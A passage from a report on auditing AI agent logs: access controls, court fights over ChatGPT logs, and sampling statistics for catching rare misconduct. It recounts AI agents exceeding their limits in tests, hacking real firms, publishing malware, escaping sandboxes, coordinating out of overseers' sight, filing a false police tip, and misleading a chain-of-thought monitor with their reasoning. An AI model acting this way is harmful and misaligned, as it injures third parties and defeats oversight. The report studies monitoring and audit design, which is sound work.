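4. The permission expires after eight hours, so he can't go back to the run a month later out of curiosity.
5. He sees a masked version first, with numbered labels for the two passengers. If he needs the full text of an email, he has to ask for it and give a reason.
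6. The system writes his name, the time, the run and his reason into an access log, and someone outside his team reads that log.

If the assistant is moving hundreds of the wrong passengers at three in the morning, Tomás can't wait for an approver to wake up. An emergency override, often called "breaking the glass", lets him open the records immediately. It also alerts the security team, and someone checks the next day whether there was an emergency.

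Several of these steps can fail unnoticed. Shi and DiFranzo warn that constant requests for approval lead to fatigue and superficial consent among people supervising agents. A colleague who receives sixty access requests a day may well start approving them unread. An access log that nobody reads helps only after somebody becomes suspicious for another reason.

Masking is easier to enforce because software can do it before any person is involved. OpenAI (2025) told a US court that it always de-identifies customers' conversations before analysing their content. It even de-identified one million ChatGPT messages for a study in which it let no researcher read the text.

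### What each reader would see

The table applies Shi and DiFranzo's account of what different readers need to Ruth's run. It describes one possible design, not any company's practice.

| Reader | Task | What they would see | What they would not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer at the agency | Repair the fault Daniel reported | The tool calls, errors and booking details, in masked form | Daniel's email, unless the fault lies there; other customers' runs |
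| Safety investigator at the model developer | Find out whether the model makes the same mistake elsewhere | The chain of thought and tool calls, alongside flagged runs from other customers | Names and account details; unflagged runs; anything under zero data retention |
| Internal auditor | Check how the agency handled the complaint | The policy in force, the assistant's permissions, the approvals, the access log and the masked transcript | Runs outside the audit plan |
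| External auditor | Test the agency's claim that the assistant changes only what users ask it to change | The same kinds of records, for cases that she requests and the agency approves | Runs she has no specific reason to request |
| Daniel | Contest the change | The change to his own seat, the authority behind it, the organisation responsible and a way to have it corrected | Ruth's messages and medical details |

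Daniel can't use any of this unless he can identify the action he objects to. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a company may have a complaints policy while the person complaining has no identifier for the action. The agency could solve this cheaply by sending every passenger on a booking a message with a reference number whenever the assistant changes the booking, so Daniel would have known about the change by Tuesday morning.

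### Letting customers see who looked

Some companies let customers see part of the access log. Google Cloud's *Access Transparency* describes such a feature for Dialogflow CX, a Google product for building conversational agents. An organisation with the required permissions can switch the feature on and read a record of what Google's staff did when they accessed its content.

Google logs all staff access to Dialogflow CX data apart from a list of exceptions, so a customer who finds an empty log can't conclude that nobody looked until it has checked whether an exception applies. The log covers the actions of Google's personnel, so a customer shouldn't expect it to show what a monitoring model has read. If the travel agency had built its assistant on Dialogflow CX, the agency would see the log entries, but Ruth would learn of them only if the agency told her.

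Companies could technically give such information to users themselves. Huynh, Seymour and colleagues (2023), in *Why Are Conversational Assistants Still Black Boxes?*, modified Mycroft, an open-source voice assistant, to record which app handled each request, what personal data the app sent out and to which outside service. Users could ask the assistant which services had received their data and get a spoken answer. The researchers conclude that makers of commercial assistants leave this feature out for business reasons rather than technical ones. Their prototype tracked only data sent to outside services, so companies would have to add the names or roles of employees who read a transcript.

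Huynh and colleagues leave open who should be able to read the audit trail, which itself contains personal data. Like a monitor's notes, an entry that gives "self-harm alert" as the reason for access reveals a lot to anyone who shares the user's account. Huynh and colleagues suggest requiring users to prove who they are and making the entries less precise, for example by rounding times to the nearest half-hour. Rounding would suit a user who wants to know whether someone looked, but an auditor comparing the log with staff shifts would need the exact times.

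### What hospitals learned

In the United States, the HIPAA Privacy Rule has required hospitals since 2003 to limit their use and disclosure of patient information to the minimum necessary for the purpose. A hospital must identify which groups of staff need which kinds of information. It may not use or disclose an entire medical record unless it can specifically justify needing all of it.

The standard does not apply when a doctor requests records to treat someone, or when the US federal health department demands records to check whether the hospital is obeying the rule. The hospital's internal auditors must still meet the standard.

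Norwegian guidance for the health sector, *Fact sheet 14*, also allows access only where there is an official need. It requires a login that identifies the person, because an entry under a shared account would not show who had looked.

Need-to-know rules have to predict who will need what, which is difficult in hospitals. Care is often unpredictable, according to the Norwegian thesis *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems*, so clinicians need to be able to bypass the controls in an emergency. In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Rostad and Edsberg (2006) used the access logs of a hospital's electronic patient records to examine how often staff bypassed the controls. So many staff used the exception mechanisms, and so often, that Rostad and Edsberg no longer considered these uses exceptions.

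Once overrides become routine, they no longer help reviewers spot misuse. Someone who looks up a neighbour's record leaves the same trace as a colleague who covers an extra ward, and there are too many entries for reviewers to question everybody. Routine overrides also suggest that the hospital had drawn its roles too narrowly for the work its staff did. An AI company can't use one hospital's logs from twenty years ago to predict how many overrides it will have. The company's engineers can usually wait an hour for approval, unlike a doctor with an unconscious patient. But the company can easily count its own overrides, and an auditor should ask for that number.

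Daniel Fabbri and Kristen LeFevre's software searches a hospital's other data for the reason for an access after it happens, instead of trying to predict every legitimate access. If a patient had an appointment at a nurse's clinic on Tuesday, that explains why the nurse opened the record that day. Their 2012 follow-up, *Explaining accesses to electronic medical records using diagnosis information*, added patients' diagnoses as a source of explanations. A diagnosis of kidney failure could explain why a kidney specialist opened the record of someone she had no appointment with. The software sets explained accesses aside, and people investigate the rest.

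Fabbri later founded a company to sell this kind of software. Internet2's *Analysis and Tools for Auditing Insider Accesses* (2017), a workshop summary of the product, gives the seller's own figure for the share of accesses the software filters out, 95% to 99%. Even if that figure is right, a hospital with 200,000 accesses a day would still have 2,000 to 10,000 to review daily. An explanation also doesn't prove that an access was proper. If a nurse reads her ex-husband's record on the day he visits her clinic, the visit explains the access even if she had no work reason to read it.

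An AI company could use the same method by comparing its access log with support tickets, monitoring alerts and court orders. Daniel's ticket would explain why Tomás opened Ruth's run. An engineer who opened a famous person's conversation without a ticket would stand out. The method should work better for AI logs than for patient records, because an engineer rarely has an unplanned reason to read a particular stranger's text.

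### Who chooses the evidence?

All these controls depend on the reader being able to say what she needs, and an external auditor often can't. Suppose again that the agency's assistant moves the wrong passenger in 30 of 100,000 runs, and that three passengers complain. If the auditor asks for the runs behind the complaints, she gets three transcripts and learns nothing about the other 27 errors.

Those 27 are still fairly easy to find once she knows about Daniel. With other faults, she has nothing to start from. The agency uses the system prompt to instruct the assistant to offer partner airlines first. If the assistant never mentioned cheaper seats on other airlines, customers would pay too much without realizing it. Nobody would file a ticket, and no monitor would flag the runs unless someone had set it up to check for this. The auditor would have to read ordinary, successful bookings to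 notice the problem.

Under need-to-know access, an approver could refuse that request in good faith, because "I would like to see whether anything is wrong" doesn't specify a record or a task that requires one. So the auditor asks about problems that she or the agency has already thought of, and the agency's approver decides which requests are reasonable. An agency could hide something by interpreting the rule strictly. The same problem can arise when a company acts in good faith. The first dataset in METR's 2026 work on OpenAI's agents was also a selection.

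### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI in federal court in Manhattan over the use of their articles, including in ChatGPT's answers. In May 2024 they asked for chat logs related to their content. OpenAI answered that it couldn't readily search for them, because it compresses old conversations for storage and only a little metadata, such as the date, stays searchable. It would have had to decompress billions of conversations to find every one that mentioned the Times.

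The two sides agreed to use a sample instead. The publishers first proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations, later asked for 120 million and finally accepted 20 million. They picked the 20 million in August 2025 from a list of metadata OpenAI had given them, and OpenAI began unpacking and de-identifying the conversations.

In October the parties disagreed about who would read the sample. OpenAI proposed to search it for agreed terms and for n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that also appear in an article, and to hand over the conversations that matched. For everything else, the parties would rely on classifiers, programs that sort conversations by type so that nobody has to read the text.

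Very few conversations would have matched. The publishers and their expert had earlier estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations contained relevant output, or 200 to 1,200 conversations in a sample of 20 million.

In *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected the filter and ordered OpenAI on 7 November 2025 to produce all 20 million de-identified conversations. She wrote that OpenAI had failed to explain why de-identification and the protective order already covering evidence in the litigation were not enough to protect its users. She also pointed to a California case in which a judge had ordered Anthropic to give music publishers an entire sample of five million records. She told the parties to keep discussing further ways to protect users.

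OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider. It argued that Anthropic had offered its whole sample voluntarily, so the California judge never had to decide whether to force such a disclosure. OpenAI also objected that whole conversations reveal more than the single prompts and answers in the Anthropic case, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). Wang refused on 3 December. She considered all 20 million conversations relevant, because those that reproduced articles bore on the publishers' claims and the others bore on OpenAI's defence, which relies partly on how much people use ChatGPT for things unrelated to the publishers' work.

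OpenAI then appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein. In its memorandum of 10 December, it made a strong case for filtering logs before outsiders read them. OpenAI argued that de-identification leaves in medical details, finances, source code and trading strategies, which can be private even if nobody can tell whose they are. It also recalled that in 2006 AOL released the search queries of 650,000 users without their names, and two reporters from the Times identified one of them.

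OpenAI relied mainly on *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, a 2010 case about thousands of wiretapped conversations. An appeals court held that the trial judge should have limited disclosure to the relevant conversations, and that a protective order was not enough because the other parties would still see the rest. In a later case about the weight-loss app Noom, a judge ordered the company to use search terms on its users' chats to avoid exposing irrelevant personal details.

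OpenAI also complained of unequal treatment. It had asked for the 82,150 chat logs of an AI tool that the Times itself used, and Wang had denied the request. In a letter of 14 November, OpenAI (2025) pointed out that the Times had resisted handing over those logs as disproportionate and too burdensome. Each side seems to have been more concerned about privacy when the logs were its own.

On 5 January 2026, Stein upheld the orders in favour of both the news organisations and the authors suing in the same litigation, according to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). He found that Wang had adequately balanced users' privacy against the relevance of the logs. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* lists the safeguards he relied on: the reduction to 20 million conversations, the de-identification and the protective order. He also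 distinguished ChatGPT users from people whose calls the government had recorded, because the users "voluntarily submitted their communications", according to a second National Law Review article (2026).

Stein could overturn Wang's orders only if they were clearly wrong or contrary to law, so he did not decide that a whole sample was better than a search. According to *News orgs win fight to access 20m ChatGPT logs*, Wang had never explained why she rejected the search proposal, but Stein ruled that she didn't have to because she had given adequate reasons for ordering the entire sample.

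Her reasoning about relevance applies to audits too. If an agency claims that its assistant rarely changes the wrong booking, an auditor needs the ordinary runs as well as the faulty ones to test the claim. A word search, like any request for named records, can miss relevant ones. It would catch a copied paragraph but could miss an answer that retold an article in other words without mentioning the newspaper. OpenAI's proposal was still fairer than a purely internal selection, because the publishers would have had a say in the search terms.

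The privacy argument is stronger than the two rulings suggest. The publishers estimated that more than 99.99% of the conversations would contain nothing they were looking for, but lawyers and experts could now read them all. Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) objected that nobody had asked or even notified the users. Users submitted their text voluntarily, but only to OpenAI, and someone like Daniel, whose friend pasted his message into a conversation, did not submit it himself.

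### The fight over the sample

On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million relevant conversations in addition to the 20 million. They dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026) describe these logs as recently discovered.

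On 9 July the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI. They accuse it of deleting conversation logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search for their content, according to Moreno (2026) in *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. They base this partly on an OpenAI expert's April testimony. The public version of the motion leaves out what he admitted, Crane-Newman reports in *Newspaper groups seek ‘serious sanctions’ against OpenAI as deception alleged*. She wrote for the New York Daily News, one of the plaintiffs.

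According to Darth Sahara's Russian news report *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик* (2026), the publishers also say OpenAI did not disclose two other samples, of 10 million and 78 million chats. The two samples total 88 million chats, so they are probably the logs that Wang ordered OpenAI to produce in March. The same report says the publishers counted about 19 billion redactions in the original sample, an average of 950 per conversation. Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Sanctions Fight Over ChatGPT Logs*, which summarizes the filings, says some of the redactions hid the names of news outlets and reporters' bylines.

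OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false". In August it asked the court to reject the sanctions, which could prevent it from using the 20 million conversations in its own defence. It denied violating a preservation order or misrepresenting its ability to search, Moreno (2026) reported in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*. The publishers were still waiting for a ruling on their main claims on 2 November, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

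If the publishers are right about the redactions, the masking removed some of the words they most needed. This could happen without bad intent, because a filter that hides people's names will also hide bylines. OpenAI had argued in December that the same process left too much private information in the text, and both complaints may be correct.

The allegation about search tools is more serious for auditors. The parties agreed to a sample because OpenAI said it couldn't search the full set, and nobody outside the company could check that claim when the publishers accepted it. An auditor who has to describe the records she wants also depends on the company to say what it can find and then to find it. Even with the whole sample, the publishers still depended on OpenAI, because it had supplied the list they picked from and done the masking.

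### Known incidents and curious insiders

The objection is much weaker when everyone already knows what went wrong. Tomás has a complaint, a booking code and a date, so he gains nothing by reading strangers' runs. In the Medicare portal case, once OpenAI had found the intrusion, Australian investigators needed complete records of what one agent did to particular systems. A random selection of OpenAI's other logs would have helped them very little.

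A need-to-know investigation can also widen. Once Tomás sees that the assistant ignored the second name on the booking, he can ask for every run that month in which the assistant changed a booking with two or more passengers. His approver can see why he needs them. That request would cover all 30 faulty runs without opening any bookings for one person. But it wouldn't lead him to the cheaper seats that the assistant never mentioned.

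Need-to-know access also guards against misuse by the people who read the logs. An employee with free access to transcripts can search for a former partner, a rival or a politician. If he has to cite a ticket and persuade a colleague, he must lie convincingly or find an accomplice, and the access log records his name whether he succeeds or not. The customer in the Finnish bank case could ask about his former colleagues only because the bank had kept such records. A company that scrapped these controls to help a few auditors would expose its users' transcripts to thousands of employees.

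An external auditor could work under nearly all the controls that apply to Tomás, including the masked text, the time limit and the access log, even if she had no particular run in mind. Only the second and third steps would block her, because they require her to name a record and her approver to judge whether she needs it. If her stated purpose were to measure how often the assistant acts against a customer's interests, the approver could review her plan for choosing runs instead of each run she opens.

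## What can a random sample of logs show, and what does it miss?

A random sample of logs can reveal a common fault that nobody suspected and show roughly how common it is. But if only a handful of runs among many thousands are bad, even a large sample will probably contain none of them. An auditor can calculate the chance of finding a bad run before reading any transcripts.

Say a list holds N records, K of them bad, and she draws n at random. Each bad record has a probability of n/N of ending up in her sample and 1 − n/N of staying out. All K stay out with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^K, so she draws at least one bad record with a probability of about

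1 − (1 − n/N)^K

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs that found six in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' computers. Four of the six runs hit the same organisation, so they were counted as one incident, making three in total. If Anthropic had instead read a random sample of the runs without error, its chances of finding such runs would have been as follows.

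| Runs read | Share of the list | Chance of drawing at least one of the six | Chance of drawing a run from all three incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 4% | Under 0.001% |
| 10,000 | 7% | 36% | 0.1% |
| 55,000 | 39% | 95% | 13% |
| 137,500 | 98% | Over 99.9% | 95% |

Discovering that something is wrong takes far less reading than finding every victim, since two of the three incidents appeared in only one run each. Even so, reading 55,000 runs at an hour per transcript would take one person about thirty years.

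### How Anthropic found the six runs

Anthropic began the review because OpenAI had disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic wanted to know whether Claude had also been able to reach the internet from environments that should have been sealed. Its staff began searching transcripts on Thursday 23 July, found signs of such access, and stopped all cyber evaluations the same day. They identified the three incidents on Friday, tried to notify the three organisations on Monday, and published an account on 30 July.

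In an evaluation run, as Nolan (2026) describes it in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, a model works on a task in a controlled environment while the company logs its actions. In the runs Nolan reports, the task was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model had to break into another machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the exercises.

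- In four runs of one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs it recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. In about an hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One of them belonged to a security company, and Claude used that company's credentials to get further into its infrastructure.
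- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application. It stopped once it concluded that the company had nothing to do with the exercise.

The earliest of these runs dated from April, so the evidence had been stored for about three months. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew the machines were online, and the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

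Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company watched some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but for most it only ran automated checks on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It does not give the sample size. A random 1% sample would have had a 6% chance of including at least one of the six runs, and a random 10% sample would have had a 47% chance. Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher at Aikido Security, told Nolan that the apparent lack of real-time monitoring was concerning.

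All 141,006 were test runs rather than customers' conversations. The models had been told to attack something, and they ran without the filters Anthropic puts on its public products. We can therefore learn almost nothing from six in 141,006 about how often Claude harms outsiders in ordinary use. Privacy was also less of an obstacle than it would be with customers' logs. The evaluation machines had no access to customer data, so Anthropic could search every transcript without first checking whether it was allowed to.

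### What the review missed

Anthropic recognised six bad runs in July, but that count was too low. It had chosen which transcripts to examine by having AI agents search for runs with possible internet access. In August, while assembling files for METR, its staff found a set of transcripts that the search had missed. One of them contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems, bringing the total to seven runs.

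A bigger sample would not have included the January run, because that run was not on the list of 141,006. The formula assumes that the list is complete, which an auditor has to establish separately.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts from security research, other evaluations, training environments and elsewhere. Software first picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

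A random sample of one million runs would have had a 1.4% chance of including any of the seven bad runs among the 481 million. A 95% chance would have required a sample of about 167 million. For finding rare events that leave a recognisable trace, software that searches every log is better than random sampling.

A log review still finds only the kinds of misconduct that somebody has defined. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four more kinds, all milder. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web access. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that Anthropic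 told the White House it had discovered these incidents in late September. In one incident, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description.

These discoveries don't contradict the September result, which concerned only incidents as severe as the first four. Its finding of "no other cases" did not mean that nothing else had gone wrong. A person who reads transcripts without a fixed list of offences could recognise a false police tip as a problem straight away, but a random sample would probably not include that transcript.

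### When a sample contains nothing bad

If an auditor reads n randomly chosen records and finds no faults, she can be 95% confident that less than about 3/n of all the records are faulty. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

The rule follows from the same reasoning as the formula above. If a share p of a long list is bad, n random draws miss every bad record with probability (1 − p)^n. This probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and it is even lower when p is larger. An auditor who wants 99% confidence replaces the 3 with 4.6. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a commentary on early medical trials, recommends being able to choose the confidence level, and an auditor looking for deleted hospital records might well want more than 95%.

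The rule assumes that the sample is a small part of the list. If 6 of 141,006 runs are bad, the rule requires about 70,500 clean runs, while the formula gives 55,000. The formula's number is lower because someone who has read 55,000 runs has already ruled out a large part of the list.

Drug researchers use the rule for side effects that did not appear in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out the paradox that a side effect nobody observed can end up with a higher official frequency than it really has. The same could happen with logs if a company or a journalist treated the upper limit as an estimate, because a rate of "up to 0.1%" could be zero.

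The limit matters most when an auditor checks a monitoring model. Suppose the monitor left ten million runs unflagged, and the auditor samples 3,000 of them and finds nothing wrong. The share of bad runs could still be as high as 3/3,000, or one in a thousand, so the monitor may have missed as many as about 10,000. That would be ten times the number of moderate alerts OpenAI's monitor raised in five months.

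If the monitor correctly flagged 200 bad runs in the same period, its recall could be anywhere from 2% to 100%. To show with 95% confidence that recall is at least 80%, the auditor would have to show that the monitor missed at most 50 bad runs, which would mean reading nearly 600,000 unflagged runs without finding a bad one. Few auditors could read that many. A company that reports finding no bad runs in a sample of unflagged runs should therefore state how many runs it read and how many bad runs the monitor could still have missed, at a stated confidence level.

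The first stage of Anthropic's wider search set aside about 472 million transcripts that Claude did not review. If someone read a random 3,000 of them and found nothing, there could still be about 472,000 bad ones in the full set. The real number is probably far smaller, because a model can hardly break into an outside company without a web or IP address appearing in its log. But that estimate is based on knowledge of how such attacks work, and 3,000 clean transcripts would add very little support for it.

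Some announcements don't include enough information for even this calculation. On 31 August, METR (2026) wrote that after an initial scan of its own evaluations it had no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and it promised more detail later. A reader can't calculate an upper limit on how often such hacking occurred without the number of runs and some idea of what the scan could detect.

The rule also applies to subgroups, but their limits are much looser because they contain fewer runs. If only 60 of the 3,000 clean runs came from hospitals, the limit for hospitals is 3/60, or 5%, even though the overall limit is 0.1%.

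Readers can estimate how large a sample they would need from the rates that developers publish. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a web summary of Anthropic's safety documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company's monitoring found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its completions (the separate pieces of text it generates) and transferring data without authorisation in fewer than 0.0002%. A reader would need at least 30,000 random completions to have a 95% chance of drawing one example of the first behaviour, and at least 1.5 million for the second.

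### Reading more where the risk is higher

An auditor has a better chance of finding harm if she samples more heavily from the runs where it is most likely. In a stratified sample, she divides the runs into groups and samples each separately, often at different rates.

The travel agency's assistant moves the wrong passenger in 30 of 100,000 runs. If the auditor reads 1,000 runs chosen at random from the full list, she has a 26% chance of seeing the fault. But the assistant can only make this mistake when it changes a booking with two or more passengers. Suppose 5,000 of the runs involve such a change. If she reads 800 of those and 200 of the rest, again chosen at random, her chance rises to over 99%. She would need to read about 16,000 runs from the full list to get the same chance, so stratifying the sample in this way also keeps about 15,000 more conversations private.

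She now has to correct for the uneven sampling rates. In the table, each run's weight is the number of runs in its group divided by the number she read from that group.

| Group | Runs | Runs read | Weight | Faults seen | Estimated faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to bookings with two or more passengers | 5,000 | 800 | 6.25 | 5 | 31 |
| All other runs | 95,000 | 200 | 475 | 0 | 0 |

Her estimate of 31 faults is close to the true 30. If she had forgotten the weights and reported 5 faults in 1,000 runs, the agency would have concluded that there were 500 faults in 100,000 runs.

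Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. A bad run with probability π of entering the sample counts as 1/π if it is sampled and 0 if it isn't. Its average contribution over all possible samples is π × 1/π = 1, so the estimate is unbiased whatever nonzero rates she chose.

An unbiased estimate can still be far off in a particular audit. She saw only five faults in the first group, so the true number there could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 70. The uncertainty is larger for the second group, where her 200 clean runs are consistent with a fault rate of up to 1.5%, or about 1,400 faulty runs. A single fault in that sample would have added 475 to her estimate.

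She could also give each run its own probability of being drawn. A monitoring model might score each run for suspicion, and she could then draw the most suspicious runs with a probability of 1 in 2 and the least suspicious with a probability of 1 in 1,000. Such a risk-weighted sample uses the monitor's scores without relying on them completely, because runs scored as harmless can still be drawn. The weights work only if she fixes the probabilities in advance and draws the runs at random. If she or someone at the agency picks the runs that look interesting, nobody knows their probabilities, so she can't divide by them to weight the results.

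No run can have a probability of zero, either, so an estimate from the model developer's logs can't cover customers with zero data retention.

Stratification depends on guessing correctly where the risk is. All seven of the bad Claude runs took place in exercises built by Irregular. A random sample from the whole list of 141,006 runs would have needed about 55,000 runs to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the original six. If a tenth of the runs had used Irregular's exercises, a sample of about 5,500 from that group would have given the same chance. But in June 2026 Anthropic had no particular reason to suspect Irregular's exercises, because it believed they were offline.

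For this reason, it is worth sampling 200 runs from the second group in the table. If the assistant's failure to mention cheaper seats cost customers money in 2% of the ordinary bookings, 200 runs would have a 98% chance of including at least one example. Small random samples are good at finding common faults that nobody has thought to look for.

### Readers who miss bad records

All these figures assume that the reader recognises every bad record she opens. If she recognises only a share r of them, her chance of finding at least one falls to about

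1 − (1 − r × n/N)^K

If a reader catches half of the bad runs she reads, a sample of 10,000 gives her a 20% chance of catching at least one of the six Claude runs, compared with 36% if she caught them all. For a 95% chance, she would need to read about 111,000 runs instead of 55,000. If she caught fewer than 39% of the bad runs she read, she could read the whole list and still not reach 95%.

The rule of three changes in the same way, from 3/n to 3/(r × n). The human team at Amazon that Kirgis and colleagues tested found 80% of the faulty tasks. If a team with that detection rate read 3,000 unflagged runs out of ten million and found nothing wrong, the monitor could still have missed up to 12,500 bad runs, rather than the 10,000 that 3/n gives.

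This correction is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that each miss is independent of the others. A reader who doesn't know that an airline booking code can cover two people will miss all 30 of the agency's faults, however many transcripts she reads. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends that when a study reports no side effects, readers ask how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thorough their methods were for detecting harm. Companies that report clean audits tend to disclose how much they checked more readily than how thorough their methods were.

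A model's own reasoning can mislead the reader of a log. Anthropic tested whether its new monitors, which read the chain of thought after a run, would have caught the incidents. They missed only the one involving Mythos 5, because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation and the monitor accepted this. Anthropic made a similar mistake in July. Its staff had found the right transcripts, but it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, partly because Claude said it believed the targets were simulated. By September it had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence to the contrary, and said it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude wrote.

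People can also dismiss correct warnings. During the spring, Anthropic's automated monitors flagged flawed training environments, including some that let a model earn rewards by cheating. Anthropic found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of these flags as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use too long.

An auditor can estimate r by mixing transcripts with known faults into those her readers review and counting how many they catch. Readers may also mark a harmless run as faulty. In the agency's large second group, one such mistake adds 475 faults to the weighted estimate, so a second person should read any run flagged there before the auditor reports the result.

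### What counts as one record?

An auditor also has to choose what unit to sample, which could be a single message, a session, everything a user did in a month, or the work of a whole group of agents.

Single messages are quick to read and reveal little about anyone, but they rarely show what an agent was doing overall. Each of the Claude runs that went wrong took between 10 and 34 hours of active work. In the January run, Claude raised the possibility that it was attacking an unrelated third party in about 1% of its reasoning passages, all at one point in the transcript. In 87% of the passages, it described its targets as part of the exercise. Someone who drew one passage at random would almost certainly have seen a model carrying out its assignment. Reading only the start of each run would not have worked either, because Opus 4.7 first encountered the real company's system at action 1,816.

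Sampling whole sessions solves this problem, but it doesn't help much when a user spreads a harmful project over several sessions. Suppose the project spans ten sessions, and a reader needs to see at least three of them together to recognise it. If she draws 1% of all sessions at random, her chance of getting three or more of the ten is about 1 in 9,000. Her chance rises to 1 in 100 if she instead draws 1% of users at random and reads all their sessions, which on average takes about the same amount of reading.

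The users an auditor samples lose some privacy. If she reads one of Ruth's sessions, she learns about a hospital appointment, but if she reads a month of them, she might also learn the diagnosis, details of Ruth's finances and how Ruth gets on with her brother. The auditor could reduce this exposure by having software compare the sessions first, much as Clio did when it exposed spam accounts among Anthropic's users, and opening a user's full history only if the comparison gives her a reason to.

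Some problems are spread across several users or runs. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents coordinated their attack on Hugging Face over several days through a shared message board that nobody had authorised. An auditor who sampled one of those agents' runs might see it read a note and try a password. To understand the attack, she would also need the board and the runs of the other agents that used it. By contrast, each of the Claude incidents involved one agent working alone, so a run was a suitable unit to sample in those cases.

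The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* notes that Reuters reported another such case in September, in which OpenAI's agents had taken over a German-language wiki and several other sites. A reader who saw one edit might reasonably take it for clumsiness, and could change her mind only after seeing how many edits there were.

The limit also depends on whether the auditor counts sessions or users. If she reads 3,000 clean sessions that all come from the same 100 users, she may have only 100 independent observations in the worst case, because one person's sessions resemble each other. The rule of three then lets her be confident only that fewer than about 3% of users are causing harm, rather than the 0.1% limit that 3,000 independent sessions would support. The four Opus 4.7 runs are a small example of this problem, because they were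 four attempts at one exercise with one misleading company name.

### How financial auditors sample

Financial auditors have dealt with long lists of mostly correct records for generations. Under ISA 530, the international standard on audit sampling, the auditor decides how much error she could tolerate and chooses a sample large enough to keep the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low. The standard does not prescribe a sample size, and she may use statistical methods or her own judgement.

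The resulting samples can be small. If the auditor is testing whether managers approved payments and can tolerate a failure rate of 5%, finding no failures in 59 random payments gives her 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5%. This follows from the rule of three, since 3/59 is about 5%.

That works for accounts because small errors often don't matter. An auditor checks whether the accounts are materially wrong, meaning wrong enough to change the decisions of someone who relies on them, and a few unapproved taxi receipts won't do that. But with the same sample size for Anthropic's test runs, 59 clean transcripts could not rule out about 7,000 bad ones among 141,006, and any one of those could be the run that published malware. The accounting method suits claims such as "the assistant asks before it pays a fee over €150", where an occasional failure costs somebody a little money, but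 not a claim that an agent never breaks into other people's systems.

Accountants also have a well-tested form of risk-weighted sampling. In monetary unit sampling, the auditor draws euros rather than invoices and then examines the invoice that each euro belongs to. An invoice for €100,000 is therefore a hundred times as likely to enter the sample as one for €1,000. Agents have no obvious equivalent of the euro. The amount an agent can spend would work for a booking assistant, and the number of records it can delete might work for one that manages a database, but neither would measure the harm from a false tip to the police.

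When looking for fraud, auditors supplement random samples with suspicious entries, such as those made just before the accounts closed or by someone who doesn't normally make entries. Auditing standards prohibit them from projecting results from these hand-picked entries onto the rest of the accounts. An auditor of AI logs could likewise read every run that a monitor flagged, as long as she keeps those runs out of her estimate for the unflagged ones.

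Under ISA 530, an auditor who wants to treat an error in her sample as a one-off must do additional work until she has a high degree of certainty that it doesn't represent the rest. Anthropic did this kind of work when it searched 481 million transcripts after the fourth incident, although it was searching its own logs.

The standard is just as strict about missing evidence. If the auditor draws a payment she can't test, for instance because the paperwork has disappeared, and no suitable alternative test exists, she must count it as a failure. In an audit of agent logs, the airline's booking record might sometimes stand in for a lost transcript. Otherwise, if a company deletes its logs after 30 days, most of the runs drawn in an annual audit would count as failures, however well its agents had behaved.

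## What have outside investigators been allowed to see?

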